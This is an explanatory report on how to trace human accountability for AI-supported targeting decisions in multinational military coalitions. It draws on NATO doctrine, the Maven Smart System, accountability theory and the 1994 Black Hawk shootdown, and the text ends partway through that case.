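# Tracing human accountability for AI-supported decisions in multinational and multi-agency military commands

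## How coalitions, agencies and AI systems share a military decision

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, predict enemy movements and recommend targets, while a human still formally decides to attack. Many of them fight in coalitions, and they draw on intelligence agencies and private companies outside the military chain of command. Human accountability for such a decision is the duty of a person or body to explain it to a forum that can question them, judge them and impose consequences. Tracing accountability means working back from an outcome to the people, data and systems that shaped it. The problem has arisen over real strikes, including one on Hawija in Iraq in 2015 and one on a school in Minab in Iran in 2026, but an invented case is easier to start with.

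An intelligence agency in nation A passes a set of building records to a coalition headquarters. There, a private company's model ranks the buildings by how likely each is to hold an enemy command post. One building near the top of the list is actually a clinic. Officers nominate it, their commander approves the attack, and a pilot from nation B carries it out.

If a bomb hits a clinic, everyone involved could truthfully describe their own part without explaining how the clinic came to be on the target list. The pilot can say that the bomb hit the building in the orders. The commander can point to a target file that the staff had checked, and the staff can point to a ranking that had worked well for them before. The company that built the ranking system can say that it picked no target and perhaps never saw the data. The agency can say that it supplied records for analysis and did not propose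 an attack.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The company's model in this story is an AI decision support system, meaning software that uses AI to sort, predict or recommend while a human formally takes the decision. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that such systems can filter and flag information, forecast events such as enemy troop movements, or prescribe an action, for instance by nominating a target. One system may do several of these things.

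Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Saying "AI"* that armed forces have had decision-support systems since the 1970s. The early systems relied on intricate decision trees. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel level and speed. The same inputs always produce the same result, and an officer who doubts it can redo the calculation. Systems that learn from data rarely allow such a check, because they extract statistical patterns from large datasets and the path from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze and her co-authors are also wary of the word "support" because it presumes that the software strengthens the human role, when in many instances the software seems to diminish that role.

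Wood and colleagues distinguish software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that says it has collected 2 billion images of faces from Russian social media, has offered its services to Ukraine. A match from such a system only identifies a person. Someone else may later nominate that person as a target based on the match, so a company can contribute to a strike without proposing one.

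An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Blanchard and Bruun explain the difference by how an error does harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something prevents it. The same mistake in a decision support system hurts nobody until a person accepts it and acts on it. Having a person always make the final decision ought to make accountability easier, but that person may become a passive approver, because people tend to trust automated outputs over their own deliberation, a tendency known as automation bias.

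The line between decision support and autonomous weapons is not always sharp. The American Patriot missile system can fall on either side, depending on how a commander configures it. The system detects and selects a target, and in manual mode the operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages without the operator. The classification matters in American policy because the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy, 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They think policymakers have neglected decision support systems on the flawed presumption that software which only shapes a decision leaves human judgment intact.

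### Who commands whom in a coalition

The headquarters in the invented strike could take several forms. Starski's *Accountability and Multinational Military Operations* distinguishes three command structures. Each state may keep command of its own troops, one lead nation may direct the rest, or a single multinational headquarters may direct everyone in an integrated command. NATO is the best-known example of an integrated command. An international organisation may also authorise or lead the operation.

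The form of the coalition affects where to look first for the person who approved the attack. Under parallel national commands, an officer of nation B probably approved it. Under a lead nation, that nation's commander more likely approved it, and the commander's government may have supplied neither the data nor the aircraft. In an integrated command, the approving officer acts for the alliance, on the advice of staff from many countries.

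None of these arrangements removes the home government from the chain of command. *Command / Control / Coordination*, a chapter in an older coalition planning manual, includes the heading "Two Chains of Command Always". One chain runs through the coalition and the other runs back to the home government, and a few terms define what each can do.

Full command is a state's complete authority over its own forces, including discipline and administration. Personnel whom a nation transfers to NATO always remain under that nation's full command, according to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025). The coalition commander usually receives operational control, a delegated authority to direct the assigned forces on specified missions. Tactical control is narrower and covers the detailed, usually local, direction of movements needed to carry out a task. The pilot from nation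 B might therefore fly under the operational control of a coalition commander, manoeuvre under the tactical control of another officer, and answer only to nation B for discipline.

Target engagement authority is a commander's power to approve an attack on a given target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lets the commander delegate this authority to subordinates if the rules of the operation permit, and requires the operation plan to list everyone who holds it. A red card holder is the national officer in a coalition headquarters who can refuse his or her nation's part in a strike. NATO dropped that term from its targeting doctrine in 2021, but a "national approval authority" performs much of the same function. This person makes targeting decisions on a nation's behalf and refers those beyond his or her limits to the home nation.

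Nation A's intelligence agency is a supporting agency, meaning that it supplies data or analysis from outside the operational chain of command. It fits none of the relationships above, and the coalition commander cannot give it orders. NATO concedes that coordination and deconfliction may be the best a commander can achieve with organisations outside the command structure.

### The targeting cycle

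Between the agency's records and the pilot's bomb lies a long administrative process. NATO divides it into six phases:

1. Commander's intent, objectives and targeting guidance. NATO's political council approves broad sets of targets, and the force commander sets out what attacks on them should achieve.
2. Target development. Analysts identify and describe possible targets, and a board checks them against the commander's guidance and the law. Valid ones go on a target list. Protected objects go on a no-strike list.
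3. Capabilities analysis. Staff match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. Commander's decision, force planning and assignment. The commander approves a prioritised list, which is a formal order to the air, land, maritime and other components to engage the targets on it.
5. Mission planning and force execution. The components plan the missions in detail and carry them out.
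6. Assessment. Staff measure the effects of the attack and track civilian casualties.

In practice the phases overlap and loop back. When a target appears too suddenly for the full sequence, staff have to finish developing, validating and prioritising it within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. NATO calls this dynamic targeting.

Autonomous weapons act only while a mission is being carried out. According to Blanchard and Bruun, decision support systems can help develop targets, track them during the mission and assess the damage afterwards, though a useful role in setting the overall goals is probably still mostly an aspiration. In the invented strike, the ranking takes place in the second phase and the pilot acts in the fifth. If the ranking was wrong, the error passed through at least a validation board, a weapons and civilian-harm analysis and a commander's approval before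 anyone released a bomb.

Three or four governments may have worked on a single target folder by the time a commander opens it. NATO members can submit candidate targets, run their own quality control before doing so, and supply finished target material. The alliance acknowledges that it lacks some of the automated tools for the later stages of target development, so it relies on its members for precise target coordinates, the choice of weapon and estimates of collateral damage.

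### Why answers were hard to find before AI

In Starski's analysis, which does not involve AI, accountability is hard to trace because a multinational operation has many actors whose authority and control overlap. A court or parliament that wants to know who made a decision has to establish which actors controlled what, and when.

The actors may not even share the rules by which they judge a target. NATO's targeting doctrine opens with pages of national reservations, some of which bear on a case like the clinic. Where there is doubt whether a normally civilian object contributes to military action, NATO presumes that it does not. The United States rejects any such legal presumption, arguing that it might demand more certainty than combat allows. If the enemy really had put a command post in the clinic while doctors went on treating patients there, the building would keep its protected status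 under the NATO text, but the American position is that military use ends that status. Two officers at neighbouring desks could classify the same building differently, each correctly by their own government's standards, so whether somebody made a mistake depends partly on whose rule applied.

Secrecy also makes accountability harder to trace. Partners are often reluctant to share sensitive intelligence, and NATO distributes target material only to those who need to know. This is a sensible way to protect sources, but an officer may approve a target without seeing the evidence for it, and nation B may have very little of the file when its parliament asks about the clinic.

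### From forecast to fielded system

The effect of AI on shared military decisions was still mostly a forecast in 2020, when Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* predicted that only some allies would have military AI, making it harder to divide the work of an operation. It also predicted that governments would resist sharing the data the systems need, that faster combat would leave allies less time for the slow bargaining by which they reach decisions, and that leaders might lack confidence in recommendations nobody could explain. Lin-Greenberg expected these problems to be worse in ad hoc coalitions, which often lack the institutions of a treaty alliance. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility*, an essay from about 2022, addressed accountability more directly by asking how coalitions would manage once one nation's AI systems passed their outputs to another's operators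 and analysts.

At the time of Lin-Greenberg's article, Maven was an American project to analyse drone video, and Google had pulled out of it after its employees protested. The name now refers to a much broader product, the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and supports planning and targeting. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that American combatant commands were already heavy users when NATO bought its own version. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase on 25 March 2025, only six months after setting out the requirement, according to its *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The buyer was in effect Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs the alliance's operations.

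NATO adopted the Maven Smart System quickly. The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). It had more than 10,000 users by the time its team was interviewed for SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reported that all 32 member nations had access at the end of November 2026, but described the milestone as "initial" operating capability. It also quoted the programme's director on mid-ranking colleagues who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Understanding of the system may lag behind access to it. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," a vice admiral told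 Janes earlier in the rollout.

Lin-Greenberg's worry about allies without AI is now somewhat less pressing, at least inside NATO, since a small member with no AI industry can use the same platform as larger ones. But an error in a shared platform could reach every headquarters that relies on it, and officers in different countries who seem to confirm one another's judgment may all be looking at the same output.

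### What AI adds to the problem

The most obvious change is in volume. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe an analyst who asks a system for targets and receives a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and a collateral damage estimate for each. The analyst picks one and requests strike options. When new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move, the system generates new options that use aircraft already on station and a munition with a larger blast radius. The officers must then weigh the greater risk to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. Although everything in the scenario works as intended, the system has framed each choice before a person makes it, and recommendations at this pace are difficult to verify independently.

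Fewer people may also have handled the evidence. AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that 20 to 50 soldiers using Maven can do analysis that once took hundreds or even thousands. The figure is second-hand and imprecise, but if it is even roughly right, far fewer analysts could later recall why a particular building looked like a command post.

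Meanwhile, the number of contributors outside the headquarters is growing. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* that NATO's system supports models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta, and that its developers built in more than 50 applications during 2025. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that Palantir's Maven reportedly incorporates Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Some relevant choices also predate the operation. Blanchard and Bruun observe that designers and developers may have to decide on generalised target types long before anyone deploys the system. In the invented strike, "the company" might be four companies, and the choice that pushed the clinic up the list might date from peacetime.

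A human analyst who misjudged a building can at least say what he or she saw in the imagery. When an AI system ranks targets, a list of sources beside a target shows what went into the ranking but does not explain why one building ranked above another. Blanchard and Bruun warn that AI systems can fail in ways that users barely perceive, and that some faults come to light only after significant harm.

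NATO's Maven team argues that software can improve accountability. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, its chief of AI, told SIGNAL Media that if a nation supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, a tag in the image's metadata can now keep it out of the targeting workflow. Previously, the alliance had to trust its staff to respect the condition. This improvement gives nations more control over what they share, but the tag only restricts who may use the data and for what purpose. It doesn't show whether the data is accurate, so Nation A's records could have been tagged correctly and still listed the clinic as a barracks.

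## When a human counts as accountable

There are several correct answers to the question of who was responsible for the strike on the clinic. An analyst in nation A had entered the building as a barracks. A validation board had the job of catching such errors. The commander approved the attack, and nation B, whose pilot dropped the bomb, might have to compensate the families. These answers use "responsible" in different senses, and some of the argument over AI and accountability arises because the two sides mean different things by the word.

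Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey how several disciplines use these words. Five senses matter here:

- Causing an outcome only means that it depended on what a person did. A bus passenger who declines the empty seat between two strangers may help to cause their marriage, but nobody would call the passenger to account for it.
- Being tasked with something is a duty that exists beforehand, like the validation board's duty to check the list.
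- Being blameworthy depends on what a person knew, intended and was able to do. A board that checked carefully against false records helped to cause the strike and may deserve no blame.
- Being liable means that a rule attaches consequences to conduct or its results, sometimes without any fault.
- Being answerable means that others can expect an account from the person on demand.

A person can be one of these without being the others. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her ship has a negligent collision. She didn't steer the ship, but the navy relieves her of command because her post makes her responsible for whatever the crew does.

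### A duty to answer to someone

Answerability comes closest to accountability but is slightly too weak, since a person might answer every question and risk nothing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Bovens describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum that can question, judge and impose consequences. The forum can be a superior officer, a court, a parliament, an auditor or even a journalist.

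The definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. If nation B's defence ministry posts a statement about the clinic but takes no questions, it has only released information. An officer who talks to a historian out of goodwill isn't accountable to that historian, because the officer had no obligation to talk. A review that can take testimony but can't affect anyone's career, reputation or orders doesn't qualify either, because Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential. Consequences don't have to follow, since the forum may find that the actor behaved well. They can be informal, such as bad publicity, and someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and parliament puts pressure on the minister.

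A forum investigating the clinic would soon face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, which is that outsiders can't easily tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. The forum could hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, treat every member as answerable for everything, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is morally the most adequate for punishment. Starting at the top suits a military hierarchy, where each officer answers to the next one up, but it works badly across a coalition because nation A's analyst and nation B's pilot may have no common superior. Holding the organisation to account might win compensation for the families without establishing who decided what.

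The actors have a corresponding problem of many eyes, because they answer to several forums that apply different standards. A court would ask whether the strike was lawful, a parliament might ask whether it was wise, and an inspector might ask whether the staff had followed procedure. The same commander could satisfy one forum and fail another.

### Someone who understood the system

Bovens's definition does not require actors to have understood what they were doing. A commander could explain to a parliamentary committee that the staff trusted the ranking, and then lose the job, even though nobody in the headquarters knew how the ranking worked.

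Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, supply a condition about understanding. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, but they say that their ideas apply equally to automated decision-making based on machine learning. In their account, a system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, and only if its behaviour can be traced to a suitable person. This second requirement is the tracing condition. At least one human among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system must

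(a) understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and

One condition for holding a person accountable for an AI-supported decision is that they understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of the decision's effects and their own role in it.

The idea comes from ordinary judgements about blame. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink knowing they would drive later. Similarly, an officer who has ten seconds to assess a target may have no fair chance to do so, but someone decided that ten seconds was enough. Another example is the pilot, who ought to check before a flight that the aircraft's automated systems will let them do their duty. Designers ought to make that check feasible.

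Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently meet either half of the condition. On understanding, they cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that setting, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could shut it down immediately. On the other half, they cite evidence that people who depend on computers for decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results.

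Their most troubling case involves no bad intentions. The programmers know the system's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept this but overestimate the system. Each group meets one half of the condition, but no one meets both, so the authors conclude that there is a responsibility gap. In the invented strike, the company's engineers might know that the ranking does poorly on old building records, while the targeting staff assume that it corrects for them.

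Meeting the tracing condition is not enough to make someone accountable, though. An engineer could understand the ranking thoroughly and feel its moral weight, yet have no say over the strike and no forum to answer to. A complete paper trail would not by itself satisfy the condition, since it might lead to a dozen people, none of whom understood the software.

### Four gaps with one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems with different causes.

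A culpability gap arises when something goes badly wrong and nobody deserves the blame, because nobody could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. Suppose the company updates its model in the same week that nation A changes the format of its records. Each change is harmless alone, but together they push the clinic up the list, and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.

In a moral accountability gap, people can no longer explain their reasons to one another. The paper's example is a doctor who can't tell a patient how the software arrived at a diagnosis. Similarly, a commander in a headquarters may ask why one building ranks above the one next door, and the analyst can only point to the score. This gap can exist even when the target is valid and no civilian is harmed.

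A public accountability gap concerns the explanations that officials owe to public forums. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace it partly to discretion shifting from public officials to software experts and data analysts, often in private companies, whose work is harder to scrutinise. Nation B's defence minister would face this gap if parliament asked how the clinic got onto the list and the company refused to disclose how its model ranks buildings.

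The active responsibility gap concerns people's duty to prevent harm. They may not realise that they have this duty, or may lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. In the paper's own military example, soldiers know that they must use a new AI-based weapon lawfully, but they use it unlawfully because their training was inadequate or because they couldn't resist pressure from their superiors.

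The remedy depends on which gap is present. Software that explained its rankings would help the analyst facing the commander but would do little for a soldier under pressure. Access to the company's files would help parliament, but it wouldn't have made the unlucky combination of updates foreseeable. Removing the AI wouldn't close every gap either, since Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies could produce gaps without machine learning.

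### Five questions for every step

Combining Bovens's definition with the conditions for human control gives five questions to ask about each person at each step, from the bomb back to the building records:

1. Did the person have the authority to approve, change or stop this step?
2. Did the person know what mattered for the choice, or have a fair chance to find out?
3. Did the person have the time and means to judge, including a real option of saying no?
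4. Is there a record of what the person chose, and on what basis?
5. Can some forum question the person, judge the answers and bring about consequences?

The test includes authority because Bovens's actor has to justify their own conduct, and nobody can justify a choice that belonged to someone else. The knowledge requirement comes from the first half of the tracing condition. The question about time and means reflects another of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's points, that a human who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but not in control. A record lets a forum check the person's explanation long after the event. The last question comes from Bovens's idea of a forum. It also supports the second half of the tracing condition, since people who expect to be questioned have more reason to see an outcome as theirs.

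A person is accountable for a step if the answer to all five questions is yes. If nobody at that step qualifies, there is an accountability gap. In the clinic case, the answers might look like this:

| Person and step | Authority | Knowledge | Time and means | Record | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation A's analyst, releasing the records | Yes | Yes, of the records' age and source | Yes | Yes | Only in nation A |
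| Company engineer, releasing the model | Yes | Of the model, but not of these records | Yes | Held by the company | Mainly the employer |
| Commander, approving the attack | Yes | Of the target file, but not of the ranking | A few minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot, dropping the bomb | Only to abort | Of the orders | Seconds | Yes | Yes, in nation B |

On these answers, the commander had authority over the attack, but only people without that authority could have spotted the error. The analyst may still be fully accountable for releasing bad records, if a forum in nation A is willing to ask about the release. The test applies to each step because asking who was accountable for "the strike" would probably lead only to the commander.

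A commander can't escape the test by avoiding the manual, because the second question covers what a person had a fair chance to find out. If someone's earlier decision caused the lack of knowledge or time, as with the drunk driver, the tracer should ask the five questions again about that decision. A person who fails the test may still be to blame. An officer who knowingly bombed a clinic on a mission so secret that no forum ever heard of it would be blameworthy but accountable to nobody.

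### Why a log is not enough

Filler distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how an output came about, from accountability, the moral and legal condition of having to answer for it. Better logs can improve traceability without making anyone accountable. AI may well help with logging. Filler argues that AI-enabled systems can record the information considered and the options rejected, often far more objectively than people can.

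A log settles only the fourth question, although it may supply evidence on the others. If an entry shows that the commander approved the attack on the clinic forty seconds after opening the target file, it proves who approved the attack. It also suggests that the commander had no time to judge, which counts against treating the approval as an accountable decision.

Even when everyone can read a log, accountability requires a forum that can demand explanations. Cranefield and Oren summarise Fox's distinction between three things an institution may be able to do: release information, demand explanations, and punish or compensate. Releasing information alone produces what Fox calls "opaque" transparency. The power to demand explanations adds a soft form of accountability, and the hard form also requires sanctions or compensation. A classified log that no outside body can read hardly counts as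 releasing information.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on people who supervise drone swarms in disasters, Longo (2026) adds that logs, reviews and formal authorisations may only "demonstrate control on paper". Operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or disagree. Blame then tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who serves as a "moral crumple zone". A log could worsen this unfairness by giving investigators a name and a time for the person with the least chance to judge.

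### Is there really a gap?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias presented the responsibility gap as a dilemma. He argued that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that learning machines undermine both, so society must give up either the machines or human responsibility for what they do. Several writers on the military reject this conclusion, for different reasons.

Kraska (2021) argues in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, a Naval War College study, that AI creates no accountability gap, because commanders are personally accountable for every weapon and method they employ. They answer to military and civilian superiors and risk political, institutional and legal sanctions, so they clearly have both authority and a forum to answer to. But this accountability comes with the post, so it would apply equally to a commander who had no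 chance of understanding the ranking and might be able to explain very little about the decision. Kraska's sanctions also include American military law, which is of limited help when the person with the relevant knowledge works for another country's intelligence agency.

West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, likewise argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility suffice, provided that commanders have the predictable systems, training and discipline they need to rely on AI for which they bear legal liability. West wrote the paper to support Canada's work on a non-binding declaration about military AI, which 54 states had endorsed by then. The declaration calls for "appropriate care", which West takes to mean conscious decisions informed by how the system functions, the person's training on it, the target and its surroundings,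 and the law.

These conditions closely resemble the questions about knowledge and the means to judge. If an army gave an unpredictable system to untrained officers, West could say that the army had failed to provide what command responsibility requires, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that there was a responsibility gap. They would be describing the same failure and recommending much the same training, so to this extent their dispute is about the word "gap". State responsibility is separate, because a state can owe reparations even if no individual has been held accountable. Not everyone thinks existing criminal law is ready for AI. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) discusses adapting command responsibility and accessory liability to it.

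The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller accepts that there is an accountability gap but denies that it is unique to machines. His 2023 article defends autonomous weapons against critics who object that the weapons are not human. A soldier who genuinely but mistakenly believes a vehicle is an enemy tank does not commit a war crime by attacking it. For Heller, a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one with human soldiers, and he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets.

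In the Lieber Institute's *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC* (law of armed conflict), law professor Chris Jenks imagines that a human crew and an AI-enabled platform each mistake a school for a command post. If the AI's behaviour was not reasonably foreseeable, nobody is criminally liable for the initial mistake, much as with human error, and Jenks thinks that anyone uncomfortable with this should explain why. He does see a complication, because other people set the system's tolerance for risk before the commander receives it, and the commander might not share that tolerance.

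Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems) is a reply to Heller. Bo agrees that human warfare already has an accountability gap and thinks it is wider than Heller suggests, but she denies that it is inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can make the comparison he wants. There is no baseline, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. With decision support, human and machine errors are also hard to separate, because people label the data and choose the assumptions, and the software then shapes what other people decide. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone in a targeting process can feel blameless. The person who estimated the casualties blames pressure from the commander, and the commander blames the intelligence. Bo suspects that "mistake" often describes a failure of the whole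 system. Heller answered her and two other critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025).

Kraska considers who must answer for a command and finds no gap, while Heller considers who is guilty of a crime and finds one in every war. Both could be right about the clinic, if the army dismissed the commander and prosecutors found nobody to charge. Heller and Bo disagree more substantially, about whether to tolerate the existing gap and whether human error is a usable standard.

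The five questions point to a weakness in Heller's comparison. His mistaken soldier may well be accountable, because he chose the target, can tell an investigator what the vehicle looked like, and has to accept the investigator's judgement. If the investigator finds that the mistake was honest, there is a gap in culpability but not in accountability. The officer who approved the clinic may be just as innocent, but if an investigator asks why the building looked like a command post, the officer may only be able to answer that it ranked high. In Heller's defence, Filler observes that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and Jenks notes that investigations of combat incidents often fail to pinpoint responsibility. How much worse AI makes this is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a great deal between systems.

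Filler maintains that any accountability gap results from "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". In *No One to Blame*, a study of AI in general, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions leave nobody able to answer, however hard everyone tries, but that accountability may become possible if the arrangement changes. The two positions on whether a gap can be closed are therefore closer than they first seem. More training for the coalition commander, for example, would not allow nation B's parliament to question nation A's analyst. To make that possible, the two governments would have to change the terms on which they share intelligence.

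## Mapping authority across nations and agencies

Before nation B's parliament can question anyone in nation A about the clinic, it has to find out which agency supplied the records, who released them, and under what agreement they reached the headquarters. An authority map records this in a diagram of the organisations and posts that can shape a decision, with a line for each relationship between them. A planning staff can draw one before an operation. Investigators can also draw one after a strike, but by then people may have reasons to be vague about who was in charge.

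### Drawing the map

It is best to start from one kind of decision on one date, since nobody would ever finish a map of a whole coalition. For the clinic, the decision is the approval of the attack. There are then five steps:

1. List every organisation and post that can supply something for the decision, approve it, change it or stop it. Write in who held each post on that date. The list should include people far from the headquarters, such as the agency's analyst and the company's engineer.
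2. Draw a line for each relationship, using a different style for command, support, advice, data supply and contract.
3. Attach to each line the document that creates it, with its dates and limits.
4. Mark every person who holds more than one post.
5. Ask the people at both ends of each line what it allows them to do. Note where their answers differ from each other or from the document.

The five kinds of line carry different powers:

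| Line | What one end can require of the other | Document to attach | In the clinic strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Obedience, within stated limits | Transfer-of-authority message, rules of engagement, national caveats | Coalition commander and nation B's pilot |
| Support | Agreed help, such as fuel | Support agreement | Nation C's tanker aircraft and the pilot |
| Advice | A hearing at most | Terms of reference for the post | Legal adviser and commander |
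| Data supply | Records of an agreed kind, with conditions on their use | Intelligence-sharing agreement | Nation A's agency and the headquarters |
| Contract | Whatever the contract specifies | The contract | The company and the government that bought the model |

A transfer-of-authority message is a nation's formal notice that it has placed certain forces under a coalition commander, specifying the level of control and when it begins. A national caveat is a limit a nation sets on what its forces may do in the coalition.

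If all the lines looked alike, a reader might assume that the headquarters could order the company's engineers to fix the model, when it may only be able to ask another government to enforce a contract. People can also come to treat advice as approval. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019) warns against letting liaison officers, who represent one force in another's headquarters, become proxy decision-makers. If a headquarters treats a liaison officer's agreement as approval from that officer's general, the map should show an advisory line with a note that people use it for approvals.

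Attaching the documents is tedious, but a line without one may mean that somebody is giving orders without authority. A Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on authorities warns that when people ignore or misunderstand them, others can characterise their actions as illegitimate or even criminal.

*Transforming in Contact* (Samuel, 2026) proposes something similar for American government agencies that share AI tools. For each type of capability, a matrix would list the legal authorities, the lead agency and the route for escalating a problem. A second matrix would show where responsibility passes between model developers, data providers, operators and vendors. Samuel also wants contracts to give investigators timely access to vendors' material. That clause is worth checking for when attaching a contract to the map, because without it an inquiry into the clinic might have no right to see how the model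 ranked the buildings.

### What a nation hands over and what it keeps

A multinational commander's authority is normally negotiated, and according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff it can vary from nation to nation. The commander may therefore have different authority over two squadrons from different nations on the same airfield. The agreements that set up the force should specify who has what authority over which units.

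Lines of authority also change over time, sometimes within days, so a map of them needs dates. In the 1991 Gulf War, France placed its Daguet Division under the operational control of an American corps commander, Lieutenant General Gary Luck, on 17 January. Six days later Luck gave operational control of a brigade of American paratroopers to the division's French commander, Brigadier General Bernard Janvier, who was still under Luck. Soon after the division captured its objective in late February, the American units returned to American commanders, except for one civil affairs company that stayed under French control until the division went home.

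A nation that gives a foreign commander authority over its troops usually keeps the power to punish them. Under current American doctrine, a foreign commander with operational or tactical control of US forces does not administer discipline. A general in Janvier's position today could send American paratroopers into an attack, but only American officers could punish one who refused to go. The United States also aims to keep jurisdiction over its personnel in criminal cases as far as possible, and American commanders should leave cases involving other nations' troops to those nations. The map needs a separate line from each post to whoever can investigate and discipline its holder, because that line will often lead to a different country from the line of command.

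American units under a multinational commander follow the coalition's rules of engagement for carrying out the mission if the US Secretary of Defense has authorised it, but they keep their own right of self-defence. If the coalition's rules seem inconsistent with that right, the question goes up the American chain of command, and the units follow American rules until someone resolves it. An American squadron on the map would therefore have both sets of rules attached to it, plus the Secretary's authorisation.

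A nation also keeps the right to refuse. The national approval authority in NATO targeting, the successor to the red card holder, exercises this right over individual strikes. The US President can also end American participation in an operation at any time. Each contributing nation normally has its own command element in the theatre, which administers the nation's troops and presents the nation's views to the multinational commander. The map should show this element separately, since caveats and refusals are likely to pass through it.

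When one officer holds two posts, it can be unclear which superior is entitled to an explanation. A chart of the coalition in Afghanistan from about 2010 puts the commander of NATO's force and the commander of US forces there in a single box. An order from that officer might be a NATO order or an American one, and the legal consequences could differ. The map should therefore record which post the officer was acting in.

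Agencies outside the armed forces rarely fit into either chain. American doctrine recommends settling relations with them before an operation, through a memorandum of understanding or terms of reference, and using coordination centres where no command relationship exists. Sometimes a civilian agency leads and the military supports it. A memorandum might well oblige nation A's agency to supply building records without naming anyone who must answer questions about them, so the data line would have a document but no named person.

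### The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. TWZ's *Tragic Friendly Fire Incidents Are Nothing New in Modern Air Warfare* describes it as the deadliest friendly fire incident involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. AI played no part in the shootdown, so the case is useful here for examining failures of authority that software did not cause.

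The helicopters and fighters belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, in which the United States and 12 other countries protected Kurds in northern Iraq. A no-fly zone barred Iraqi aircraft north of the 36th parallel. The passengers included American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes who controlled each force in the operation. The American commander in Europe had delegated operational control of the US Army and Air Force units to a task force commander at Incirlik in Turkey. The task force commander had only tactical control of the Turkish, French and British forces, because their parent commands had kept operational control. Below him, an air component had operational control of the fighters but only tactical control of the Army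 helicopters, which flew for a separate Military Coordination Center in the Iraqi town of Zakhu.

An AWACS, a radar aircraft that tracks and directs other aircraft, was flying over Turkey. Its crew was responsible for warning and controlling everyone in the zone. An officer on board, called the Airborne Command Element, acted as the "eyes and ears" of the air component's director of operations.

The helicopters left Zakhu and flew deeper into the zone, where the two F-15s had just arrived to check for hostile aircraft. The fighter pilots found slow-moving radar contacts and twice reported them to the AWACS, but nobody told them that friendly helicopters were in the area. By their account, electronic checks failed to identify the contacts as friendly. Each pilot then made one visual pass and looked at the helicopters for two to four seconds, but was flying too fast and too far away to have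 much chance of seeing their markings. With extra fuel tanks on their sides, the Black Hawks resembled armed Hind helicopters, which Iraq flew. The lead pilot shot down one and told his wingman to shoot down the other.

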